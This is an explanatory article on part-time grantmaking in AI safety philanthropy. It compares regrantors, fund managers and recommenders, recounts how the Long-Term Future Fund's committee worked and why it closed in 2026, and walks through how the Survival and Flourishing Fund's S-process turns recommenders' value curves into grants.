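# Part-time grantmaking in AI safety: regrantors, fund managers and recommenders

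## What are regrantors, part-time fund managers and recommenders?

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropy funds much of it, mostly with money from a small number of very rich donors. Few of these donors pick every grant themselves. Some rely on foundation staff, and others on people who evaluate grants part-time alongside a main job, often in AI safety research or running an organisation.

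These part-time grantmakers work in three kinds of role. A *regrantor* receives a budget from a donor or a program and chooses grants alone, though the organisation that pays out the money must approve them. A *fund manager* sits on the committee that decides which grants to make from a fund pooled from many donors. A *recommender* assesses applications in a grant round and states how much good it would do to fund each one, and a formula converts the views of several recommenders into dollar amounts. The funding platform Lightcone Commons calls recommenders *evaluators*.

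### Who can decide a single grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommendation of $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of newcomers try out research projects. The only donor in the 2025 round was Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

Several people helped set the figure. Before the round, the camp had won a Speculation Grant of $20,000, a fast grant that one person makes from a budget the Fund provides. Twelve recommenders then assessed the round's applications. The formula, known as the S-process (for "simulation process"), attributed the whole $200,000 to the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, a panel concerned with concentrations of power, and nothing to the six on the Main Track. Tallinn could still adjust the amounts at the end. Of the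 total, $110,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would owe only if other donors gave too. The money was to go to Ashgro, a charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and paying out funds for projects that have no charitable status of their own.

The camp could have raised the same sum in other ways. Tallinn could have given the money directly. A salaried program officer at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, could have investigated the camp and proposed a grant. A committee at the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for early-stage projects, could have voted on it. Committee members scored each proposal and funded those above a certain average, according to a former participant in the committee's work who commented on the 2023 launch post of Manifund, an online funding platform. A single regrantor on Manifund could have decided to fund the camp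 after a conversation, and Manifund's staff would then have checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and within the platform's mission. The staff expected most such grants to take less than two weeks, whereas a Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months.

Speed is the obvious difference. The number of people who have to be convinced probably matters more for what gets funded. A regrantor's enthusiasm is enough by itself. Under an averaged vote, lukewarm colleagues can sink a project that one member loves. The S-process sits somewhere between the two, since a few recommenders can carry a project while the rest contribute nothing. (The zero from the Main Track does not prove that its members disliked the camp. Once someone else is covering a project's costs, the next dollar there is worth less, and a recommender may prefer to spend it elsewhere.)

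### The three roles compared

Some funders use other names for regrantors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls the people who make its Speculation Grants "Speculators". Lightcone Commons has "direct grantors", whom a funder invites to make immediate grants on their own from a set budget. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also allocates money to that project, the first $10,000 of that allocation refills the grantor's budget. Both roles have the essential feature of regranting, which is that one person can make a grant without waiting for a panel.

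Fund managers read applications, investigate some of them and vote on grants. Despite the title, they don't manage investments. Recommenders do similar reading but never vote on a grant as a group. They also have less formal authority, since funders on Lightcone Commons keep full control of their money and can ignore every evaluator.

| | Regrantor | Fund manager | Recommender or evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
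| Whose money? | A donor's, divided into personal budgets | Many donors', pooled in one fund | That of one or more large funders |
| Decides alone? | Yes, subject to the paying organisation's checks | No, the committee votes | No, a formula combines several people's views and the funder has the last word |
| How long does the role last? | Until the budget runs out; Manifund planned its first round for six months | Open-ended; the Long-Term Future Fund's committee served until the fund closed in 2026 | One round, though some people return |
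| Paid? | Not at Manifund in 2023; the earlier FTX Future Fund did pay | Varied between managers | At Lightcone Commons, 2% of the money given on the evaluator's advice |
| Typical grant | $1,000 to $200,000 at Manifund's launch | $10,000 to $150,000 | Median of about $240,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round |

The 88 recommendations made in 2025, which the last cell summarizes, ranged from $15,950 for the Millennium Project to just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project.

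One person can hold more than one of these roles, at the same time or in succession. Caleb Parikh headed the Long-Term Future Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was a recommender in the 2025 round and became an evaluator on the new platform in 2026. So the table describes kinds of authority more than separate groups of people. When one funder rejects a project, some of the same people may evaluate it for the next funder.

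The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of why this authority might go to people with other jobs. It argues that full-time grantmakers spend too little time in contact with research or with building organisations, and so rarely develop the conviction to back promising but unfashionable ideas. The fund therefore relied largely on people who did this work themselves and spent a minority of their time on grantmaking. The post also concedes that dedicated staff are a great help in getting through large numbers of small applications. Much of the disagreement about part-time grantmaking is over which of these two considerations matters more.

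### How the roles developed

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019 with a first round of $2.01 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, pioneered regranting and, by Manifund's account, distributed about $100 million in six months. Manifund adopted the model in 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2 million. Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund closed that August, and the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, replaced it. In September the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its largest round.

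### Four ideas behind the arguments

Grantmakers have borrowed or coined a few terms for the problems they all face, and disputes about part-timers usually turn on one of them.

*Deal flow* is the supply of funding opportunities that reach a grantmaker. A researcher who hears over lunch that a colleague wants to leave a company and start a project has found an opportunity that an application form could not provide. A large part of Manifund's case for regranting was that regrantors could search their own networks and fields for projects that established funders would miss. But a few weeks after the regrantors got their budgets, Manifund said that they were making grants more slowly than expected, and hoped that a public launch would bring in more applications. Personal networks evidently did not supply enough projects by themselves. Lightcone Commons has instead imported applications from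 Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and a third program, grantmaking.ai, into one pool for many evaluators to read.

*Adverse selection* occurs when applicants whom other funders rejected for undisclosed reasons tend to end up with the funders who know least. For example, a foundation may reject a founder after learning privately that the founder misled a previous donor, and the founder may then apply to a regrantor who hasn't heard about it. A part-time grantmaker in the same field may hear a warning that an outsider would miss, or may know only the founder's friends and so miss it too. Sharing notes helps, and evaluators on Lightcone Commons can show their assessments to every funder and evaluator in the round. But each evaluator chooses how widely to share, and people tend to withhold sensitive information like this.

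*Hits-based giving* means accepting that most grants will achieve little for the chance that a few will achieve a great deal. A fund that backs ten new projects may do very well even if only one survives and grows into an important research group. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page similarly describes the new fund's money as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". However, a bold grantmaker and a careless one can have the same record for years, and a regrantor with a small budget may never make enough grants for anyone to tell which kind they are.

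*Counterfactual impact* is what a grant achieved beyond what would have happened without it. If a second funder would have paid for the same project a month later, the first funder's money bought about one month of work, however good the project was. Lightcone Commons points out that this gives donors a reason to wait. Investors in companies want to go first because early money buys more equity, but charitable funders want to go last because anything others pay for leaves them more to spend on what they alone care about. To address this, the platform has funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, though this doesn't settle how much difference any one contributor made.

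### How much money is involved

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for most of the field as of November 1. Manifund is one of the funders it lists, and many of the figures are best guesses from public information. The four funders most relevant here compare as follows for 2025.

| Funder | Given or recommended in 2025 | Number of grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
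| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $41,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 20 | $58,000 |

Coefficient Giving, which has salaried program officers, thus gave almost ten times as much as the other three combined. The amount given through part-time grantmakers looks likely to grow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026 recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Lightcone Commons expected its first round to distribute about $45 million, and by mid-November it had announced that those grants were decided. But Coefficient Giving is also growing, and has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks for 2026.

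The same dollar can appear in more than one of these totals, as Manifund warns. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund with about one full-time worker, sent $1.75 million through its Manifund account in 2025. Close to a third of Manifund's $6 million therefore also counts toward that fund's total, and the $6 million is not a measure of what regrantors gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023 also includes $9.62 million organised by a separate program, Lightspeed Grants. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first Lightcone Commons round, and that money could easily be counted twice in a total for 2026.

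Funders listed in separate rows can also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the two main funders of Coefficient Giving. In 2026 he also supplied $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, to which Tallinn supplied $34.10 million, and both men joined the first round of Lightcone Commons. Three different sets of judges have approved a grantee with money from all three, but the grantee may still depend heavily on one donor.

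The totals also differ in what they count as grants. About $9.7 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 total consisted of matching pledges, which the funder pays only when outside donors also give. Coefficient Giving's $409 million combines $324.3 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks generally, and its public database omits some large AI grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's row covers a period when the fund was near its end. Through 2024 it gave $5 million to $6 million a year, in 100 to 200 grants.

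Dollar totals are least useful for showing who funds a project first. Of the 88 recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, 82 went to applicants who already had a Speculation Grant, and those earlier awards made up about $7 million of the $34 million that the round recommended. The overlap is partly due to the rules, because a Speculation Grant guarantees an application a place in the round. Even so, someone with a personal budget had nearly always approved a grant before the recommenders' views went into the formula. About 40 people now hold such budgets, worth around $20 million in all by Manifund's count. That is more than three times what Manifund itself moved in 2025, but the table has no separate row for these budgets.

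## How did the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time committee work, and why did it close?

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to EA Funds, the family of donor-supported funds it belonged to. The average grant was about $43,000. Nearly all the people who chose the grants had other jobs, and the number they made varied widely. The committee made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, almost a third of the lifetime total, but only 20 in all of 2025.

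### From application form to payment

Applicants filled in an online form. At first the committee took applications in rounds, three a year by 2020, and later it accepted them at any time. It rejected roughly 40% at a first screening because they were out of scope or clearly too weak. The chair assigned each of the rest to one manager, the "principal investigator", who read it closely and often interviewed the applicant or spoke to references. The investigator then wrote a short assessment of the benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored the application from −5 to +5.

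Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund explained this to donors in August 2023, when the threshold was 2.9. Two managers, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, illustrated it with fictional projects blended from real applications.

One of the projects is for a recent master's graduate to spend nine months on safety evaluations of AI systems with a senior researcher, at a cost of $75,000. If, hypothetically, the investigator scored it +3.5 and the chair +2.5, the average would be 3.0 and the project would be funded. A +2 from a third manager would lower the average to 2.67, and the project would be rejected even though all three thought fairly well of it. A month or two earlier, when the threshold was 2.5, it would still have been funded with the third score.

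In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that Zhang hosted, one manager wrote that two or three managers usually looked at each application, with more for borderline or especially important cases. Another wrote that a single person evaluated the vast majority of grants, and the chair then did a sanity check. The two accounts are consistent if the chair was usually the second reader. Either way, most applications didn't get anything close to a full committee vote. The managers were too busy to discuss grants much, so they had few chances to find out where they disagreed.

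The scores were also rough. Managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear the bar, and they scored carefully only near it, so a project averaging 4.5 was not necessarily better than one averaging 3.8. The bar changed with the supply of money and applications. Zhang and Parikh estimated what each level of the bar would cost, given the applications of early 2023.

| Threshold | When it applied | Cost of funding everything above it for six months | A project that would pass |
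|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Before November 2022 | $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer scientist to try theoretical AI safety research, after an earlier grant for retraining had produced little |
| 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | $5 million | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish |
| 2.9 | August 2023 | Between $1 million and $5 million | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety over four months |

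The committee never spent $7.5 million in six months while the 2.0 bar applied, because it had fewer good applications then. A common borderline case was a student or recent graduate of a leading university with a research idea that excited a mentor but not the managers. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score between 2.0 and 2.5. The same student would probably have got a grant in the summer of 2022 but not the next spring.

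The managers' approval was formally only a recommendation, and a host charity ran its own checks before it paid a grant. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announced its April 2019 grants, the host was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. By 2023 the host was Effective Ventures, which preferred not to handle grants below about $2,000 because of the overhead. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund spun off from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, and its *Our grantmaking process* describes almost the same steps, with a threshold between 2.5 and 3.

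### How the committee fell behind

The Long-Term Future Fund's workload was manageable in 2020, when its committee handled about 50 applications and gave away about $450,000 per round. That December the fund listed five volunteer managers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal.

Wage and Toner soon left, and by May 2021 the regular team was down to three, with Bergal as chair. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a report on that spring's grants, Bergal (2021) expected the fund to be able to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. The fund brought in temporary "guest" managers to help the smaller regular team.

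The biggest change Bergal pushed for as chair was replacing the three yearly rounds with rolling applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) guesses that this made the fund a good deal more useful, because hardly anyone else would consider any kind of project at any time of year. But it also removed the quiet periods between rounds, which made the work harder to fit around a demanding job. Instead of planning for three busy stretches a year, managers had to work steady hours and track a separate deadline for each applicant.

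Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications rose from 211 to 878, grants from 34 to 263, and the money granted from about $1.3 million to $9.1 million. The acceptance rate rose from 16% to 30%, which added to the workload because accepting an application generally takes more work than quickly rejecting one. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, more people applied, each decision mattered more because less money was available elsewhere, and the aftermath took up nearly all of at least one manager's time.

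EA Funds promised on its website to answer applicants within eight weeks, and typically within four. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the median response took 29 days, about as long as the typical time it gave. The mean, which Bergal calculated over a different period, was 54 days, and the gap suggests that a minority waited for months. One critic in the 2023 question session had heard of applicants who sent several emails after the deadline and waited weeks more for an explanation.

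Zhang accepted most of this criticism, but Parikh thought it unfair. In 16 months the committee had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended over 300 grants, mostly with part-time people, and he doubted that comparable funders were faster. Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that 80% of foundations took longer than two months. That may well be right, but many applicants were individuals who had to decide whether to take another job, and the fund had set the eight-week limit itself.

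The fund's part-time managers made many grants for the hours they worked. One manager estimated that the fund made about 250 a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers, while a team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made 350 to 450 with seven or eight. That is roughly 170 grants per full-time worker, compared with about 50. The figures for Open Philanthropy are guesses, and its grants were far larger, so its staff had reason to spend longer on each. Still, the difference gives some idea of how little attention the fund's managers could give each application.

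Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame but thought the arrangement did not suit the volume of applications. Managers had no boss and no reliable hours, and they put off the fund's work when their main jobs got busy. Gleave had left by 2023, as had two later recruits, Evan Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan. Newcomers needed closer checking, and Bergal spent the most time per application on those investigated by the least experienced managers, so constant turnover added to her backlog as chair. She thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", which probably made the job less attractive to the people it needed.

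In a reply to Bergal, Kagan argued for hiring managers with more time and less expertise. In Kagan's experience, busy experts relied on their personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew had a much easier time. The experts also tended to avoid ambitious new organisations, which take longest to assess.

Bergal had some experience of lowering the hiring bar, and it had gone badly. Weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject an excellent project, or missed a serious problem with a bad one. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full application herself. Joel Becker, another commenter, suggested training junior grantmakers to rate the risk of harm and send only the risky approvals to a senior colleague. This might have saved Bergal some time, but it would not have caught good projects that a junior person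 rejected, though Becker noted that a similar check could be used for rejections. Parikh also favoured creating junior posts over hiring more managers near the hiring bar, though someone would have had to supervise the junior staff.

### The 2023 separation from Open Philanthropy

Bergal left for another reason. She had joined Open Philanthropy's staff in April 2021, two months after becoming the fund's chair. Open Philanthropy had historically supplied about 40% of the fund's money, and in the year before the split it paid all of EA Funds' running costs. Bergal's supervisor there, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of Effective Ventures and regularly advised Parikh, who ran EA Funds.

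After the FTX Future Fund shut down, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted the field to have a grantmaker that was visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down as chair in October. Max Daniel, who chaired a sister fund and also worked at Open Philanthropy, was leaving too. Parikh hoped more independence would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. Some of the fund's managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or the Open Philanthropy employee evaluating EA Funds thought necessary.

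Open Philanthropy also stopped giving a fixed amount. For six months, it would instead add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. Parikh thought the Long-Term Future Fund could spend $1 million a month on good projects. He expected donations of about $120,000 a month, which the match would turn into $360,000, leaving a shortfall of $640,000. Donors could close the gap by giving another $213,000 a month, which the match would triple.

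For a while, money was the limit. Managers raised the threshold to 2.9 and held back applications that had passed the old one while they waited for donations or tried to interest other funders, which lengthened the delays. In an appeal by EA Funds (2023), Habryka rated the projects that the next $1.3 million would fund among the best opportunities of his time as a grantmaker. Later that year, the Long-Term Future Fund was still describing promising applications it had rejected for lack of money.

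Donors responded fairly well. EA Funds (2023) announced on December 21 that it had used up the full $3.5 million match. This implies that it raised at least $1.75 million from other donors and $5.25 million altogether in under five months, slightly more than the $1 million a month Parikh had asked for.

A new chair proved harder to find. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Zhang, Parikh and Bergal, 2023) advertised the post on October 5, and hiring was still unfinished on November 21. One manager had said the ideal person would know AI alignment deeply, but need not be among the very best scientists, and would be reliable week after week. Such people usually have other good options, as Parikh had already found when hiring managers. EA Funds' *We are currently hiring for the following roles* later listed the search under "resolved or inactive", without naming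 an appointee. Parikh was leading the fund when it closed.

### Why the grants nearly stopped

The number of grants fell again after 2025, to 13 in 2026 by Manifund's count. The earlier drop was also steeper than Manifund's range of 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 suggests, because the fund made well over 200 in its peak year.

Slow record-keeping may explain a little of it. In late October 2026, EA Funds added seven grants from early that year to its public database, raising the recorded total for 2026 from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. Its payout chart shows a higher total, $1.52 million across 18 grants. The fund also kept some grants private, and these made up 11% of its recommended funding between January 2022 and April 2023. But the database would have to be missing at least 80 grants from 2025 for that year to reach even the bottom of the earlier range.

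A shortage of money is a much better explanation for 2023 than for 2025. The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, roughly three times what it gave away in all of 2025. Unless most of that money arrived in 2026, the managers could have funded many more projects in 2025 than they did.

New funders are another possible explanation, and Parikh emphasises how many had set up large programs for small grants. But some of the largest came too late to matter in 2025. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, all but 27 of them that year. There was also still demand for small grants. When the grantmaking.ai program offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and could fund only 33. The new funders do help to explain why the managers felt able to leave. An earlier appeal for donations, *A qualitative case for LTFF*,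 had argued that the fund must continue until other organisations filled the gaps it covered, and by 2026 several were trying to.

Legal difficulties probably played a smaller part. The timing roughly fits, because EA Funds became independent of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2020 and rejoined it in mid-2025. But Parikh says that most of what the fund supported was well within what the Centre could do. Difficulties with the rest couldn't by themselves have cut the number of grants by four-fifths or more. They could have had an indirect effect, because the unusual grants took up a disproportionate share of the managers' time.

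The managers' lack of time seems the most likely main cause of the closure. The problem was already serious in 2023, and the fund apparently never got the full-time chair who was meant to fix it. In April 2026 Loïc Watine, the new director of EA Funds, wrote that some applicants had waited too long for decisions, particularly where capacity was stretched. He also thought the funds had put too little effort into fundraising and communication. It is hard to be more certain without application counts and response times for 2025.

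### Parikh's reasons for closing the fund

Zhang had heard people talk about replacing the fund since starting as a volunteer in early 2022. By September 2023, Zhang had become more pessimistic about finding a replacement and was working almost full-time on EA Funds to try to fix the existing fund.

Watine originally wrote in an April 2026 post that EA Funds was hiring full-time leadership for the Long-Term Future Fund, who would write a new strategy and by default rename the fund. A later version from EA Funds referred more vaguely to leadership for grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. The committee's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had therefore decided on full-time leadership at least four months before the committee announced its departure.

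In his August announcement, Parikh wrote that he and the other managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had chosen to step back, and he didn't present the closure as something the host imposed. He said the reasons he gave were his own and that his colleagues might not share them. One was that the managers had better uses for their time. Habryka, for instance, had just launched Lightcone Commons, which might help many new projects start.

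Another reason concerned the kind of judgment grantmaking needs. Donors connected with AI companies may soon have billions of dollars to give away, and many people in AI safety conclude that the field needs more hours of evaluation. Parikh thinks a more serious bottleneck is the ability to notice important considerations that others underrate and act on them decisively. He therefore prefers judges who work in the field, even though full-time staff cope better with volume. He adds that full-time grantmakers find it harder to change direction once they've made commitments to the community.

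The fund's history clearly shows that part-timers struggled with volume. It doesn't show whether they had better judgment, because Parikh doesn't compare their grants with those of full-time staff. Kagan's account suggests their judgment may have been worse, since a manager with very little time may fall back on a friend's opinion of the applicant. Working researchers may be good judges because their main job keeps them close to the research, but that job also kept them from answering applications.

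Parikh's last reason was friction with the host charity. Many of the grants he liked most went to individuals or for-profit companies, or to work close to policy and advocacy. These created legal complications or risks to the Centre's reputation. Over time Parikh found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around [the Centre's] operational realities". He thought the Centre had struck a reasonable balance, but it wasn't the one he wanted. This has little to do with whether managers work part-time, because a full-time team at the same charity would face the same risks. EA Funds still accepts applications for grants of this kind and, as Parikh understands it, is trying to make them easier to process.

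About $2.8 million of the remaining money stayed under the old managers' direction, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects (those meant to improve the long-run future). They planned to spend most of it through the first Lightcone Commons round and the rest through their normal process. The other roughly $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Parikh thought this arrangement was faithful to the donors, who had given because they trusted particular managers. It also meant that nobody had to lower the standard for grants just to spend the money.

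Habryka was a manager of the closing fund and also ran the platform that would receive much of its money. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its 5% in fees, worth about $100,000 on a contribution of $2 million. One reader replied that fees were a lesser problem than personal ties, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

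Applicants who had agreed to let other funders see their applications did not have to reapply to Lightcone Commons, and Parikh promised an answer to everyone with a pending application.

### The Transformative AI Fund

Parikh argued against giving the old fund's name to a new team, because its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people and their successors should have to earn their own reputation. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, heads the new fund full-time. EA Funds advertised for an associate program officer to work with him, and Parikh is an adviser.

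EA Funds' case for the fund starts from an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. At that scale, the field would run short of organisations able to use the money well. New organisations usually begin with small grants, and EA Funds thinks a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. Few large funders want to make grants that small. Founders also need quick answers, since many are choosing between a new project and a PhD or a secure job. EA Funds believes a full-time team can answer more quickly and reliably than the fund's predecessor did.

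Its main evidence comes from another of its funds, the Animal Welfare Fund, which got full-time leadership and in little more than a year increased its annual fundraising from about $3 million to $10 million. Watine calls this the "proof of concept" for the whole group. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case in a different field, and it shows success at raising money more than at choosing grants. Watine still values part-time managers for their expertise and connections, but thinks that strategy, donor relations, finding good applicants and explaining the work publicly all need someone's full attention.

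It is not yet clear how much faster the new fund will be. Its stated response time is six to eight weeks, no faster than the old committee promised in 2023, and in the autumn the fund warned on its application form that answers were taking longer than usual. EA Funds had said at the launch that the first months would be bumpy, and declined to set a target until it could commit to one. Lundin, the fund's full-time head, also does some part-time grantmaking as an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

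EA Funds promised to publish a first quarterly report on the new fund before the end of 2026, with performance figures and a description of its grants, and asked people to judge the fund by its reports. As of early December, it had not published one. On November 1, EA Funds' public grants database listed no grants from the new fund, but the database then covered only the period through the end of June, before the fund existed. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the fund and does not include it among its recommended programs, according to its donor guide *Effective Altruism Funds*.

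## How does the S-process turn recommenders' judgments into grants?

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund gave an application a single score, whereas each recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund states how they would allocate any sum of money. The funders decide how far to trust each recommender, and software then calculates the grants. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, "S-process" is short for "simulation process" because recommenders and funders can simulate many ways of delegating the money.

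Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the rounds. Oliver Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the software and has since built Lightcone Commons on the same ideas.

### From application to value curve

The deadline for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round was April 22. Charities could apply from most countries, and companies mainly from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Individuals needed a fiscal sponsor. An application that received a Speculation Grant within two weeks of the deadline was guaranteed a place in the round. A recommender could also "whitelist" an application without one, though the Fund describes this as rare. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

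In 2026, the recommenders first skimmed all the proposals, about 200, up from about 120 the year before, and scored their interest in each from 0 to 4. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the six recommenders on the Main Track, recalls in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the organisers asked them to do this in an hour, which would allow about 18 seconds per proposal.

Next, recommenders claimed the proposals they wanted to investigate properly, and each had to form an opinion on at least 50. Twelve recommenders would therefore produce at least 600 opinions. That is an average of three per proposal, about the number of people who usually read an application at the Long-Term Future Fund. Popular proposals presumably got more opinions than obscure ones.

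A recommender expresses an opinion of a project by drawing a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the project already has. The curve normally slopes downward, because a sensible project spends its first money on what it needs most. For example, the first $80,000 might pay a small group's only researcher, while anything beyond $300,000 would sit in the bank. Only the comparison between projects matters, so a recommender who doubled every value on every curve would recommend the same grants.

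The recommenders also write notes on the proposals, question each other about them and hold meetings. They redraw their curves as the discussion changes their minds.

### How the software allocates the money

Suppose that a recommender called Ana has $60,000 to give and likes two projects. She thinks the first dollar to project X is worth 10, and that the value falls in a straight line to 0 once X has $100,000. For project Y the value starts at 6 and also reaches 0 at $100,000. If X has received x thousand dollars and Y has received y thousand, the next dollar is worth:

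- 10 − 0.1x at X
- 6 − 0.06y at Y

The software hands out the money in small slices, giving each to the project where it is worth most at that moment. The first $40,000 goes to X, which lowers the value of another dollar there to 6. After that, the software splits the money between both projects so that their marginal values stay equal. The budget runs out when 10 − 0.1x = 6 − 0.06y and x + y = 60, which gives $47,500 for X and $12,500 for Y.

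At that point another dollar would be worth 5.25 at either project, so Ana could not do better by moving money between them. Adding up the value of each thousand dollars gives 432.5, compared with 420 if she had given everything to X and 408 if she had split the money evenly.

The same two curves show what Ana would do with a different budget. With $40,000 she would fund only X, and with $160,000 she would give X $85,000 and Y $75,000. This matters because recommenders don't learn how much money they will direct until the end of the round.

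The funders decide how much each recommender directs by drawing similar curves for the recommenders. A funder's curve for Ana shows how valuable it would be to let her direct another dollar, given how much she already directs. Suppose a funder with $60,000 draws the same curve for Ana as she drew for X, and the same curve for a second recommender, Ben, as she drew for Y. Ana would then direct $47,500 and Ben $12,500.

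In practice the software does both calculations together. It takes a slice of the money, say $1,000, and assigns it to the recommender to whom the funder most values giving the next dollar. It then allocates the slice to the project with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves, updates all the marginal values, and moves on to the next slice.

The updating can make the results hard to interpret. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns and direct $60,000 each. Ben considers X worthless, but he values the first dollar for Y at 10, and this value falls to 0 once Y has $100,000. By the time Ana has put $40,000 into X, Ben has put $40,000 into Y, and another dollar for Y is worth only 3.6 to Ana, so she keeps funding X. X ends up with $60,000 from Ana alone, and Y with $60,000 from Ben alone. Anyone who saw only the final figures might think Ana disliked Y, although she would have given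 it $12,500 without Ben.

Ben cannot stop Ana from funding X except by persuading her to lower her curve or persuading the funder to trust her less. So a project with one strong supporter can do better than one that everybody mildly likes, but a single trusted recommender can make an expensive mistake.

The method also leaves recommenders tempted to let someone else pay. If Ana expects Ben to fund a project they both like, she can draw a low curve for it and save her money for something else. The discussions probably discourage this, since she would have to defend a curve she didn't believe in.

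At the end, the funders can adjust the computed amounts by hand. In 2026, nine outside organisations could also comment on 30 to 35 of the proposed grants but had no power to decide.

The curves extend beyond the available budget, so they can guide other donors too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed what the recommenders would have funded with more money.

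### Tracks and the 2026 Main Round

The Fund divides its recommenders into three tracks. The Main Track has the broadest remit. The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. Applicants can flag a proposal for one of the two specialised tracks, but all recommenders can evaluate every eligible application.

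The Fund published the results on September 30, 2026. Manifund records the totals as they stood on October 15:

| Source of the recommendations | Number of recommenders | Estimate before the round | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | None given | $10.40 million |
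| Total | 12 | $14–28 million | $63.13 million |

The 115 grants were for 114 organisations. Tallinn, who had funded the 2024 and 2025 rounds alone, supplied $34.10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz supplied the rest. The total had been about $1.4 million higher two weeks earlier, before the Fund withdrew one recommendation. Manifund still gave the lower figure on November 1. The Fund warns that some details may change again.

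The Freedom Track's total of $31.22 million is the amount the two funders gave on the judgment of three recommenders, whether or not the projects were about freedom. Each Freedom Track recommender directed more than $10 million on average, compared with about $2.2 million for each Main Track member, but the amounts may have differed widely among the three.

Moskovitz's arrival explains part of the overshoot, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund made its estimates when Tallinn was the only funder. But Tallinn's contribution alone exceeded the top of the range. The extra money also doesn't explain why the Freedom Track directed half of the total when it was supposed to direct about a seventh. The funders evidently valued its recommenders far more than the organisers had expected. Earlier estimates were closer. For the second half of 2023, the Fund estimated $9 million to $21 million and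 distributed $21.29 million.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is an artificial participant, and its name suggests that its curves are the average of the real recommenders' curves. In the example above, the average value of the first dollar would be 8 for Y, which both Ana and Ben like, and 5 for X, which only Ana likes. The synthetic recommender would start with Y, while Ana would start with X. If it works this way, about a sixth of the 2026 money was allocated using a version of the averaging that the rest of the process avoids. That would give the funders a way to support projects with broad but moderate appeal.

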